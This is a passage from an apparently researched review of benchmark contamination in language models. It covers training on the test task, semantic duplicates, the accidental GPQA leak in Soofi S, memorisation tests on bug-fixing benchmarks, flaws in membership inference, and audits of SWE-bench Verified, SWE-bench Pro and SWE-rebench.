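Corrected labels also help test for memorisation, because a model that had memorised the published answers should keep giving them even where experts have rejected them. Philippov and colleagues' reviewers changed 211 labels, and GPT-5.5's answers mostly matched the new ones. This shows little about GPT-5.5, because the reviewers saw only items where at least six of eight versions of that model differed from the published label. Leading models from other companies provide better evidence, and the corrections raised their accuracy on these items by 65 to 76 points. But the test works only for labels that experts changed, because where the published label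 was right, a model that had memorised it would give the same answer as one that worked out the label from the sentence.

A model that reproduces wrong labels is more suspicious. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a test for classifying scanned documents, estimates that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong. If the test set has the same error rate, a model that always chose the right category would score about 89.5%. A model that scores 98.8% must therefore match most of the wrong labels. It could have learned the original annotators' habits from training data with the same mistakes, or seen copies of the test documents. The audit found duplicates in the dataset, and removing them lowered accuracy.

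## Giving every model the same practice on the task

Developers who want a high score on a well-known benchmark can train their models on the test task, using questions of the same type and format but not the test items themselves. This could explain part of the gap between old and new tests, because developers can only prepare for a benchmark that already exists and have the most reason to prepare for famous ones.

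Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that developers began to describe such preparation in their technical reports in late 2023. Qwen's developers added instruction data (requests paired with good answers) to their pretraining text, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining text to resemble question answering. Google and Meta chose the mix of text for Gemma and Llama 3 by comparing benchmark scores across different mixes. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that automatically ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to any question, so a developer can tailor training text to a benchmark without including copies of it.

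### Fifty-six models on two benchmarks

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Because newer models often use more computing power, the team estimated each model's training compute, C, as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For Llama 2 7B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, this gives about 8.4 × 10²² operations. They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

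accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r + error

Here r is the score from guessing, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and α is how fast accuracy rises after that. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute. θ was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

The team then fine-tuned all the models on the same practice data and retested them. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 maths problems from two public collections. Afterwards, newer models no longer had a significant advantage on either benchmark. On MMLU, θ fell to −0.005, half a point in favour of the older models. Practice helped the older models much more, and some that had scored no better than guessing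 made double-digit gains.

The team also created the advantage artificially by fine-tuning a group of older models on the practice data. These models outperformed their original versions by slightly more than the newer models had outperformed the older ones. Giving both groups more practice removed the lead.

The date may matter less than who trained the models. When the team instead compared models trained on both English and Chinese with those trained mainly on English, the bilingual group led by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, but equal practice removed that lead too.

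### Familiar formats

A further experiment suggests that the newer models' advantage on MMLU came from the question format. In the usual versions of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the model never sees a list of options, and the evaluator checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Newer models had no significant advantage on these versions. A large advantage appeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues turned the same questions into lettered multiple choice, like MMLU, and the advantage on MMLU disappeared when they removed its lettered options.

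A model that had memorized the answers should have done better in both formats. Leakage is still possible, since a leaked copy with lettered options might help only in the lettered format, but greater skill at choosing between letters is a simpler explanation.

The team repeated the main comparison on five more benchmarks, including MuSR, which sets reasoning problems in short stories. These benchmarks are harder and have a narrower range of scores, so the table gives the newer models' advantage as a share of the difference between the best and worst models' scores.

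| Benchmark | Released | Advantage of newer models | After equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | 15.3% | Not significant |
| GSM8K | 2021 | 25.0% | Not significant |
| MATH (hardest problems) | 2021 | 10.0% | A third smaller |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2022 | 9.7% | 40% smaller, not significant |
| GPQA | 2023 | 14.5% | Not significant |
| MuSR | 2023 | 12.1% | Not significant |
| MMLU-Pro | 2024 | 13.7% | 19% smaller |

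The organisers of a public leaderboard chose GPQA and MuSR partly because they thought contamination was unlikely. Newer models still scored higher than older ones on both benchmarks until every model was given the same practice on the task. This is good evidence that familiarity with a task can raise scores even when the test questions haven't leaked.

This result is weaker evidence that such practice favours old benchmarks. The newer models' advantage was largest on GSM8K but among the smallest on MATH, which is just as old. It was almost as large on GPQA as on the older MMLU. Practice with multiple choice probably helps on multiple-choice tests of any age, so it would widen the gap between an old test and a new one mainly when the new one has an unfamiliar format or question type.

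### Whether practice could hide a leak

Leaked items may still have raised scores, even though older and newer models scored equally after practice. Almost all 56 models came out after both benchmarks, so the two groups may have been equally exposed, and comparing them can't detect inflation they share.

It could also miss a moderate difference between them. With a more flexible curve for compute, the newer models' remaining advantage was −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K, with standard errors of 0.9 and 3.2. An advantage of 1 point on MMLU or 6 on GSM8K would still fit the data, and 6 points is well above the average drop from GSM8K to GSM1k.

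Fine-tuning might also make a model forget leaked items. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found that the effect of leaked questions can disappear completely with enough further training. In one experiment, this took about five times the amount of text considered optimal for the model's size, which would be roughly 700 billion tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters. The practice data came to only about 90 million tokens for MMLU and 600 million for GSM8K, counting all three passes. Even after that much training relative to model size, questions repeated 144 times still had a significant effect.

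Practice may even make a leak's effect on scores more visible. In the experiments for *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, researchers put five copies of the GSM8K test into the first 2 billion of 25 billion training tokens. After practice on GSM8K's separate training problems, the contaminated models outscored the clean ones on the test by more than 2 points in all but one case. With ordinary fine-tuning, they gained almost no lead on altered GSM8K problems, so their lead on the original test was probably inflation. These models had at most 4 billion parameters, but the result makes it less likely that equal practice erased the effect of a large leak.

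Practice can still reduce the inflation from a leak by raising the score a model would get without the leak. Suppose a leak gives a model the answers to a random quarter of a test. If the model would otherwise score 40%, the leak adds 15 points. If practice raises that score to 60%, the same leak adds only 10. Comparing models after equal practice therefore doesn't measure how inflated their original scores were.

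The practice data could also contain close copies of test items, in which case every model would train on them. One of the two maths collections, MetaMathQA, consists of machine-written variations on the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, and some of these variations may closely resemble test items.

### Applying the method to an old and a new test

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared older and newer models on one benchmark at a time. To compare an old benchmark with a new one, researchers could give a model suspected of contamination and an older comparison model the same practice in both benchmarks' formats, then test both models on each benchmark. The invented scores below show how this would work.

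| | Old test | New test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected model, before practice | 84 | 70 | 14 |
| Suspected model, after practice | 86 | 79 | 7 |
| Comparison model, after practice | 62 | 57 | 5 |

Practice halves the suspected model's gap to about 7 points, so the other 7 probably came from greater familiarity with the old test. The comparison model predates both tests, so its 5-point gap is an estimate of their difference in difficulty. Subtracting it leaves about 2 points that might be inflation, or about 4 if the difficulty adjustment uses log-odds.

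Practice would also make old comparison models more useful by raising their scores above chance. The Pythia models scored at chance level on MMLU before practice, but afterwards they did about as well for their compute as the Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 models.

However, the practice has to suit both tests equally well, because practice that suits only the old test could create a gap that looks like leakage. The multiple-choice practice data mostly had four options per question, while MMLU-Pro has ten. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the newer models' remaining advantage fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant.

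The choice of practice data can matter even more for reasoning tests. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several collections. The model's score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

A proposed method needs only one solved example. The model then practises on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, and training rewards it for giving the answer it reaches most often. GSM8K and the older MathQA ranked models quite differently before this practice, and their rankings agreed much better afterwards.

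This method is poorly suited to studying leakage, because a model that has memorised a leaked answer will give it often and be rewarded. Wang and Heckel also let models practise on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half, which at least avoids training on the scored questions. The results were nearly the same.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) applied equal fine-tuning to 61 models across 24 benchmarks, mainly to study whether different benchmarks rank models in the same order. Agreement between rankings can't rule out a leak that raised every model's score equally.

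### Where practice becomes contamination

Training problems can resemble test items so closely that it is hard to tell practice from contamination. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for "semantic duplicates", training examples that are worded differently from a particular test item but teach a model enough to solve it. They searched 1% of the pretraining text and all of the later training data of Olmo 3, an open model, then used a language model to judge the closest matches.

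They found semantic duplicates for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks from 2021, and for 76% of a set of Codeforces problems. The usual filters for removing test items missed most of these duplicates. The best single filter caught 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones.

Many of these matches are not copies of test items. One MBPP task is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the match is another program that does the same thing. Programmers have written such functions for decades, so a new test with the same task would have semantic duplicates on the day of its release. A high rate of such matches is therefore weak evidence of how long a test has been public.

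Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of half of a test's items, then scoring it on both halves. The results in the table are percentages.

| | MuSR | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 66 | 46 |
| Exact copies: half in training data | 88 | 63 |
| Exact copies: other half | 87 | 49 |
| Semantic duplicates: half in training data | 86–88 | 55 |
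| Semantic duplicates: other half | 86–88 | 54 |

The difference between the halves is the best measure of inflation from seeing particular items. The difference was 14 points for exact copies of MBPP but only 1 or 2 for semantic duplicates. On MuSR, both halves improved by about 20 points, so nearly all of the gain came from practice with that kind of problem, though some of it may have come from the worked solutions, which a stronger model had written.

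Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization" when the gain doesn't extend to related tests. After training on the MuSR duplicates, Olmo 3 did no better on another set of mysteries, but its score there was close to chance, so an improvement could easily have gone undetected. After training on the MBPP duplicates, its score on HumanEval rose from 55% to 67%, which looks more like a real improvement in programming.

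In another experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items into 10,000 training examples. Three models trained on this mix scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other MuSR items than versions trained without the duplicates. The researchers call this rate of duplication realistic, but they took it from MBPP, whose tasks are unusually common, and they found no natural duplicates of MuSR.

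### Rephrased questions from GPQA Diamond

A German research consortium accidentally contaminated Soofi S, an open German–English model (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*). To train the model on the test task, the consortium meant to add paraphrased training questions from 25 standard benchmarks to the later part of pretraining, but the data also included paraphrased test questions from GPQA, in English and German.

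GPQA has no separate training questions. Its only set of questions is labeled "train", the default on Hugging Face, and the consortium's software selected data by that label. The paraphrased questions included some from GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset on which developers often report scores. People outside the project noticed the error when they examined the published dataset, and the consortium confirmed it in July 2026.

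During this part of training, the model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, or about 22 more correct answers. The developers saw nothing suspicious, because the rise was gradual and other scores rose by similar amounts. The score on HumanEval rose by 18.3 points, and the score on MMLU's science and maths questions rose by 9.0.

This is clear evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how much of the 11-point rise was inflation. Droste and colleagues report no version of the model trained without the GPQA questions, and some of the rise would probably have happened anyway. They withdrew the GPQA scores and recalculated the model's averages. A similar leak could add much less to the leading models' scores, since the top score listed in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) is already 95.45%.

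Droste and colleagues now check each dataset against a list of approved training sets, which would have prevented this error. They also search the final training data for word sequences that match their tests, though this may miss paraphrases.

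## Do models recognise old bug-fixing benchmarks?

Outsiders could find the GPQA questions in the training data for Soofi S because the consortium had published that data. For most models, they can only check whether the model seems to recognise a test. Bug-fixing benchmarks suit this kind of check. Each task gives a model a real program with a fault, and the reference solution is the original programmers' repair, which is usually in a public code repository. Defects4J, one of the most widely used of these benchmarks, has been public since 2014.

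Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, tested nine open models on five of these benchmarks. For comparison, they collected 250 Java and 250 Python files from 2024 repositories, which the models had probably not seen.

### Two measures of recall

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how predictable a text is to a model, with lower values meaning more predictable text. It is the average log-probability per token with the sign reversed, and is similar to the familiarity measure that Zhang and colleagues used on GSM8K. An NLL of 0.15 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the correct tokens is about 86%. At 0.85, it is about 43%.

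The other measure, 5-gram accuracy, is the share of five-token sequences that a model reproduces exactly. Ramos and colleagues split each file into sections and picked five evenly spaced points in each section. At each point, they gave the model the preceding code and compared the next five tokens it produced with the real ones.

Both measures are hard to interpret without a comparison. Code is repetitive, and the models reproduced nearly half of the sequences even in the 2024 files. Larger models also tend to predict all code better, whether or not they were trained on it. A low 5-gram accuracy doesn't rule out memorisation either. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the expected code with an extra line break, which counted as a miss.

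### Defects4J and newer Java code

The table shows results for six of the models on three sets of Java code. GitBug-Java is a 2023 benchmark of recent bugs, made partly to avoid leakage.

| Model | NLL: Defects4J | NLL: GitBug-Java | NLL: 2024 code | 5-gram: Defects4J | 5-gram: GitBug-Java | 5-gram: 2024 code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| codegen-multi 6B | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 82% | 55% | 48% |
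| CodeLlama 7B | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 64% | 58% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 56% | 52% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 64% | 53% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 0.79 | 1.08 | 44% | 38% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1.03 | 51% | 45% | 41% |

Defects4J was the most predictable of the three sets for all nine models. The gap was by far the largest for codegen-multi, a Salesforce model with a 2022 cutoff, whose NLL on 2024 Java code was 5.63 times its NLL on Defects4J. When Ramos and colleagues gave it the start of a function from one of the Defects4J solutions, it wrote the next 12 lines word for word, including the comments.

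For Llama 3.1 70B, the NLL on GitBug-Java was 1.27 times the NLL on Defects4J. Comparing the two models' ratios exaggerates the difference between them, because the comparison sets differ. The ratio for codegen-multi is 3.82 against GitBug-Java, and Llama's is about 1.9 against 2024 code. Llama still shows much less sign of memorisation. Ramos and colleagues think this is because it trained on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 1 trillion for codegen-multi, so any one file would leave less of a trace.

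A ratio of 1.27 could also come from differences in the code. GitBug-Java and the 2024 code are both recent, yet Llama's NLL on the 2024 code is about 1.5 times its NLL on GitBug-Java, a larger gap than the one between GitBug-Java and Defects4J. Ramos and colleagues warn that their new repositories may have a different distribution from the models' training data. They took only repositories with at least 100 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity, but the benchmarks draw on more prominent projects.

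Differences in the code can't easily explain the result for codegen-multi. If Defects4J were just simpler Java, it should be easier for every model by a similar factor, but the ratio of 2024 code to Defects4J is between 1.3 and 2.4 for the other eight models. The 5-gram accuracy of codegen-multi stands out on Defects4J but is ordinary on the 2024 Java code.

Even so, a model can recognise a file without having seen the repair. The repaired files differ from the faulty ones by only a few lines, so a model trained only on the faulty version would also predict the repaired one well. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BenchChecker* with three code models trained on The Stack v2, a dataset they could check for each repair. Four likelihood measures were almost useless for distinguishing repairs that were in the training data from those that were not. One repair changed a single value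 from "1" to "right", and the measures gave almost the same result for both versions.

Ramos and colleagues also didn't measure how many bugs the models could fix. Their results are strong evidence that codegen-multi had seen code from Defects4J, but they don't show how much this would inflate its score.

### SWE-bench Lite, a new benchmark made from old code

SWE-bench takes its tasks from problem reports ("issues") on 12 open-source Python projects. SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, came out in 2023, after codegen-multi's training cutoff. The model still predicted it better than Python code from 2024, with a negative log-likelihood (NLL, where lower is better) of 0.38 compared with 0.73, and a 5-gram accuracy of 65% compared with 42%.

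The source date explains this, since some of the bug fixes in SWE-bench Lite are from 2017 and the projects themselves are older. Ramos and colleagues found 83% to 92% of the benchmark's repositories in The Stack, depending on the version. The share was 80% for Defects4J and 39% to 61% for GitBug-Java, which is also from 2023.

BugsInPy, another Python benchmark, came out in 2020, before SWE-bench Lite, yet the NLLs for the two benchmarks differ by at most 0.02 for each of the nine models. If release date mattered much, BugsInPy should have clearly lower NLLs.

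Wu and colleagues searched The Stack v2, a public training set, for the repairs themselves, which measures exposure better than checking whether a repository is present. They found 78.9% of the repairs in SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset from August 2024, and 71.8% of those in Defects4J. The Stack v2 ends in September 2023, so it had captured most of the SWE-bench Verified solutions almost a year before the benchmark existed. Xu and colleagues found almost no SWE-bench items in web pages, so searching web text alone can miss this kind of exposure.

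The Python results also show that the 2024 code is an unreliable baseline. It was more predictable than SWE-bench Lite for five of the nine models, which would be odd if the models had memorised SWE-bench Lite and the two sets were otherwise alike. The new Python files may be simpler or contain older code. Ramos and colleagues noticed some files that seemed to be adapted from earlier ones, though they had tried to filter these out.

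### Membership tests that detect a text's date

A membership test is a method for deciding whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Many of these tests use likelihood, and for several years they seemed to work well. Much of this apparent success came from comparing old training texts with newer unseen ones.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five methods for detecting whether a text was in the training data of the Pythia models. That training data, the Pile, has a held-out part drawn from the same sources, so the seen and unseen texts should differ only in whether the model trained on them. The usual measure, AUC, is the probability that a method ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, and guessing gives 0.5. The best method reached 0.579 on Wikipedia articles with the largest model,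 and AUCs on GitHub code went as high as 0.72.

The team then replaced the unseen Wikipedia articles with ones created from August 2023 onwards and kept the training articles from before March 2020. With these articles, the best method reached 0.796. The model was the same, but the new articles had less in common with its training data. On average, 13.9% of their seven-word sequences also appeared in that data, compared with 39.3% for the original unseen articles. Duan and colleagues conclude that a cutoff score chosen on such articles tests for a shift in time instead of membership in the training data.

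In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried to separate training texts from other texts using only the texts, without the model. They tested these "blind" methods on eight datasets that researchers had used to evaluate membership tests, and beat the best published test on all eight.

The clearest case is WikiMIA, which compares Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 with pages about events from after the start of 2023. With at most 5% of unseen texts wrongly flagged, the best membership test identified 43.2% of the training texts. Checking only whether all the dates in a text were before 2023 identified 52.3%. A classifier that used only which words appeared identified 94.7%.

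Choosing texts closer in time reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. One dataset compares scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a label used for submissions to a conference with a March deadline. In other datasets, the two groups had no clear difference in date but had been selected slightly differently, as happened with the rebuilt ImageNet test.

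Comparing Defects4J with 2024 code has the same weakness as WikiMIA. A blind classifier could probably separate the two sets by the libraries the code uses. But that difference between the sets is the same for every model tested, so it can't explain why codegen-multi differs so much from the other models.

### Later membership tests

Newer studies try to make the seen and unseen texts comparable from the start. *CheckMIABench* (2026) uses models whose developers shuffled the training text and saved copies of the model during training. Text used before a given copy was saved counts as seen, and text used only afterwards counts as unseen. Because the order is random, the two groups have the same distribution. It also includes blind methods as a check. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) matches seen and unseen texts on quality, time range and wording, and adds a mismatched version to show how much the mismatch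 matters.

Membership tests on single texts remain weak under fairer conditions. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used one of the strongest known methods, which requires training many additional models for comparison. The method worked better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

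Tests on whole collections are more promising for benchmarks, since the question is usually whether hundreds of items leaked. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership tests can succeed when they pool evidence from many documents. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) also tests entire datasets, but it needs unseen text from the same distribution for comparison, which old benchmarks rarely have. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes generating this text with a model and correcting for the remaining differences between the generated and real text.

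These methods have not replaced the flawed ones. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, a November 2026 review, found that many studies still assembled their seen and unseen texts after the fact, often without matching the two sets.

### OpenAI's case against SWE-bench Verified

Companies usually give users only a model's text output, so outsiders can't calculate likelihoods for commercial models. They can still try to make a model recite test material. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI used this approach to explain why it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had created.

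OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task. GPT-5 knew the description, the reference repair and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details that its own prompts had not revealed. Another model judged how much new information appeared, and a further check looked for cases in which GPT-5 had given too much away. All three models reproduced specific material from some tasks:

- **GPT-5.2** received a task number and part of a sentence about a login function in Django, a web framework. The function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. The model produced the exact repair, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention.
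- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only a task number. It gave details of the problem and the repair, down to the line numbers.
- **Claude Opus 4.5** received a task number and a short description of a change to the astronomy library Astropy. It named the right file and function and quoted four lines of code with the comment above them.

The Gemini example is the best evidence of exposure to the benchmark or the repair, because the prompt revealed almost nothing. The Claude example is weaker because the lines Claude quoted were in Astropy's code until the repair deleted them, so a model could have learned them without seeing the repair or the benchmark. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model could recite.

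In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), human experts revealed each task's description to a model piece by piece and checked whether its responses included correct details they had not yet given it. Every model tested showed clear signs of leakage in more than 65% of tasks, and revealed details of the repair or its tests in more than 18%.

Models may be guessing some of these details correctly, since a problem report about login functions, for example, suggests where the faulty code might be. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but also up to 53% of the time on code from outside the benchmark. The 23-point difference indicates familiarity better than the 76% does, though the right files may also have been harder to guess in the outside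 code.

### Faulty tests on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI also found many faulty tests. It examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in 82 (59.4%). In 49 of those, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the description never mentioned, and so rejected correct repairs. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The remaining seven had other problems.

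The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model had trouble with. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500. If nobody could solve them from the description alone, the highest possible score without a leak or a lucky guess would be 83.6%. The top score at the time was 80.9%.

These faults make contamination more helpful to a model, because one that has memorised the fix can also meet requirements the task doesn't state. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model correctly suggested in its written reasoning that Django had added it around version 4.1. If the model solved all 31 only because it had memorised such information, this added 6.2 points to its score. The total inflation could be lower, because the model may have guessed some requirements,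 or higher, because memorisation may also have helped on ordinary tasks.

### Estimates of the effect on scores

Wu and colleagues tried to remove the contaminated tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They counted a task as contaminated if its fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff and the model seemed to have trained on that project. The benchmark's leading system solved 394 of the original 500 tasks (78.8%) and 130 of the 174 that remained (74.7%).

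The effect was larger on harder tasks. Among tasks that would take a programmer one to four hours, the same system solved 10 of the 17 contaminated ones (59%) and 9 of the 25 clean ones (36%). With so few tasks, the 23-point difference has a standard error of about 15 points. The other leading systems show a similar pattern, but they all attempted the same tasks, so they add little independent evidence.

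The clean tasks may also differ in difficulty, because most are tasks whose repair somebody later removed or rewrote, which may happen more often in complicated code. A model may still have trained on an older copy of the project that contained the repair.

For the best system built on each model, the overall drop shrank from 42.5% of the original score for 2023 models to 5.2% for 2025 models. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models rely less on memory. The pattern could also arise if the clean tasks are harder, because weak models would then lose a large share of their low scores while strong models would solve most tasks of both kinds.

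Chen and colleagues kept the same tasks but renamed files, functions and variables, rearranged and rewrote some of the code, and reworded the task descriptions, without changing what the programs did. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models. Renaming alone lowered the scores of the three models tested that way by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the descriptions lowered them by at most 2 points.

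The disguise might have made the tasks harder for any model. As a check, Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise, whereas its score on SWE-bench Verified had fallen from 46.8% to 35.6% with the disguise. A proportional fall on the newer tasks would have meant solving only four or five fewer than the 19 it solved, so chance could have hidden it. The number of steps the model took is more convincing evidence, because the disguise raised it by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the newer tasks.

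This is good evidence that the model was relying on its familiarity with well-known projects, but weaker evidence that contamination inflated its score. A programmer who had used Django for years would also work more slowly if every name in it changed, even if they had never seen any of the repairs.

### Lower scores on SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in 2025. Leading models initially scored 23.3% on its public tasks, while the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were around 75% in the second half of 2025. This gap of about 50 points is not necessarily the amount by which scores on the older test were inflated.

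However, Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro to be harder. According to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), it has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, while SWE-bench Verified has only Python tasks. The SWE-bench Pro tasks are also longer. A model with no exposure to either test would probably score lower on SWE-bench Pro, so we can't tell how much lower from the gap between the two scores alone.

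The newer test, SWE-bench Pro, may also have leaked. OpenAI found contamination in it with the same method, although the cases were much rarer and no model recited a complete repair. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both mentioned signs of memorisation in footnotes to their own SWE-bench Pro results. Any memorisation that inflated SWE-bench Pro scores would narrow the gap.

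Faulty tests distort the comparison further. The top score on SWE-bench Pro rose to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark and stopped recommending it in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249.

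Some of these faults don't lower scores, because the tests check too little and let incomplete repairs pass. OpenAI puts these at 4.1% of the benchmark by one count and 9.4% by the other. Apart from these, around a quarter of the tasks have hidden or misleading requirements, so a model relying only on the descriptions should score about 75% to 77%. The top score of 80.3% suggests that models guessed or remembered some of the requirements, but the margin is small and depends on the reviewers' judgement.

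### New tasks from SWE-rebench

For *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) built software that continually collects new Python tasks from GitHub. They compared tasks from January 2025 with tasks of the same kind from March and April, using the same simple agent for every model and running each model five times. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by six of the 13 models, and their SWE-bench Verified scores where available.

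| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, January | SWE-rebench, March–April |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | – | 31.1 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7 | 21.7 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2 | 19.1 | 21.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1 | 8.2 | 11.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3 | 8.2 | 9.3 |

Only GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse on the later tasks. Among the others, Qwen2.5 72B rose from 8.2% in January to 9.3% in March and April. GPT-4.1's fall of 4.4 points could be due to chance. Judging from the published percentages, there were about 117 tasks in January and 105 in the later period, so the standard error of the difference is around 5 points. The paper's error figures, of about 1 point, cover only the variation between runs.

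The lack of a drop provides little evidence about older tasks. Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and the December version of DeepSeek-V3 all came out before January 2025, so neither set of tasks could have been in their training data. Their scores suggest that the later tasks were no harder, so these models are useful for comparison.

Every model that Badertdinov and colleagues tested on both benchmarks scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than on SWE-rebench's March–April tasks, by 1.7 to 18.4 points. They suggest that contamination may have inflated some of the older scores. But people checked the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while SWE-rebench relies on automatic checks, and its developers acknowledge that some of its tasks may be impossible to solve from the description. SWE-rebench also draws its tasks from 169 projects, while SWE-bench Verified uses 12 famous ones.

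The two versions of DeepSeek-V3 allow a slightly better comparison, because the differences between the benchmarks were the same for both. The March version scored 4.5 points higher than the December version on SWE-bench Verified but 0.6 points lower on the March–April tasks. A general improvement in bug fixing should have raised both scores. The 5.1-point difference between these changes could come from leaked repairs or from more training on tasks similar to those in the older benchmark. It could also be chance, because variation between runs alone gives this figure a standard error of almost 2 points, and the small number of tasks adds further uncertainty.

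A stricter test would collect new issues from the same 12 projects and have engineers check them to the same standard as SWE-bench Verified. The old and new tasks would still differ because the projects' code has changed over the years.

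## Keeping the source and changing the question

*Test of Time* uses two kinds of question written from the same scientific papers. After the models' training cutoffs, scores fell on one kind and rose slightly on the other, so the way a test is written can determine whether a post-cutoff drop appears.

### Theorem questions and blank-filling questions

*Beyond Memorization* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, started with 20,277 maths and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025 on arXiv, a public archive of research. The team used two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, to find theorems with a single definite answer and turn them into questions. The team discarded questions that needed fewer than six steps of reasoning. The final set has 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers.

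They tested eight models, two from each of four developers, with different cutoffs. Accuracy averaged over the models and the two subjects was 2.19 points higher on questions from papers posted after the cutoff, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 3.78. The table shows the maths results.

| Model | Training cutoff | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | October 2023 | 49.1% | 45.6% | −3.5 |
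| DeepSeek-R1 | October 2023 | 32.8% | 35.0% | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | 24.4% | 19.2% | −5.2 |
| o4-mini | June 2024 | 48.8% | 50.4% | +1.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | July 2024 | 33.0% | 35.8% | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | August 2024 | 27.9% | 29.4% | +1.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | 19.2% | 23.3% | +4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 39.3% | 42.4% | +3.1 |

With about 33 maths questions per month, the change for a single model has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so none of these changes is clear on its own. The average change in maths is only 0.8 points, so most of the overall rise came from physics. The interval for the overall rise is also probably too narrow, because all eight models answered the same questions. If the later papers happened to produce easier questions, every model's score would rise. Zhang, Dev and colleagues suggest that this may have happened,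 since arXiv has grown quickly and may now contain more trivial papers.

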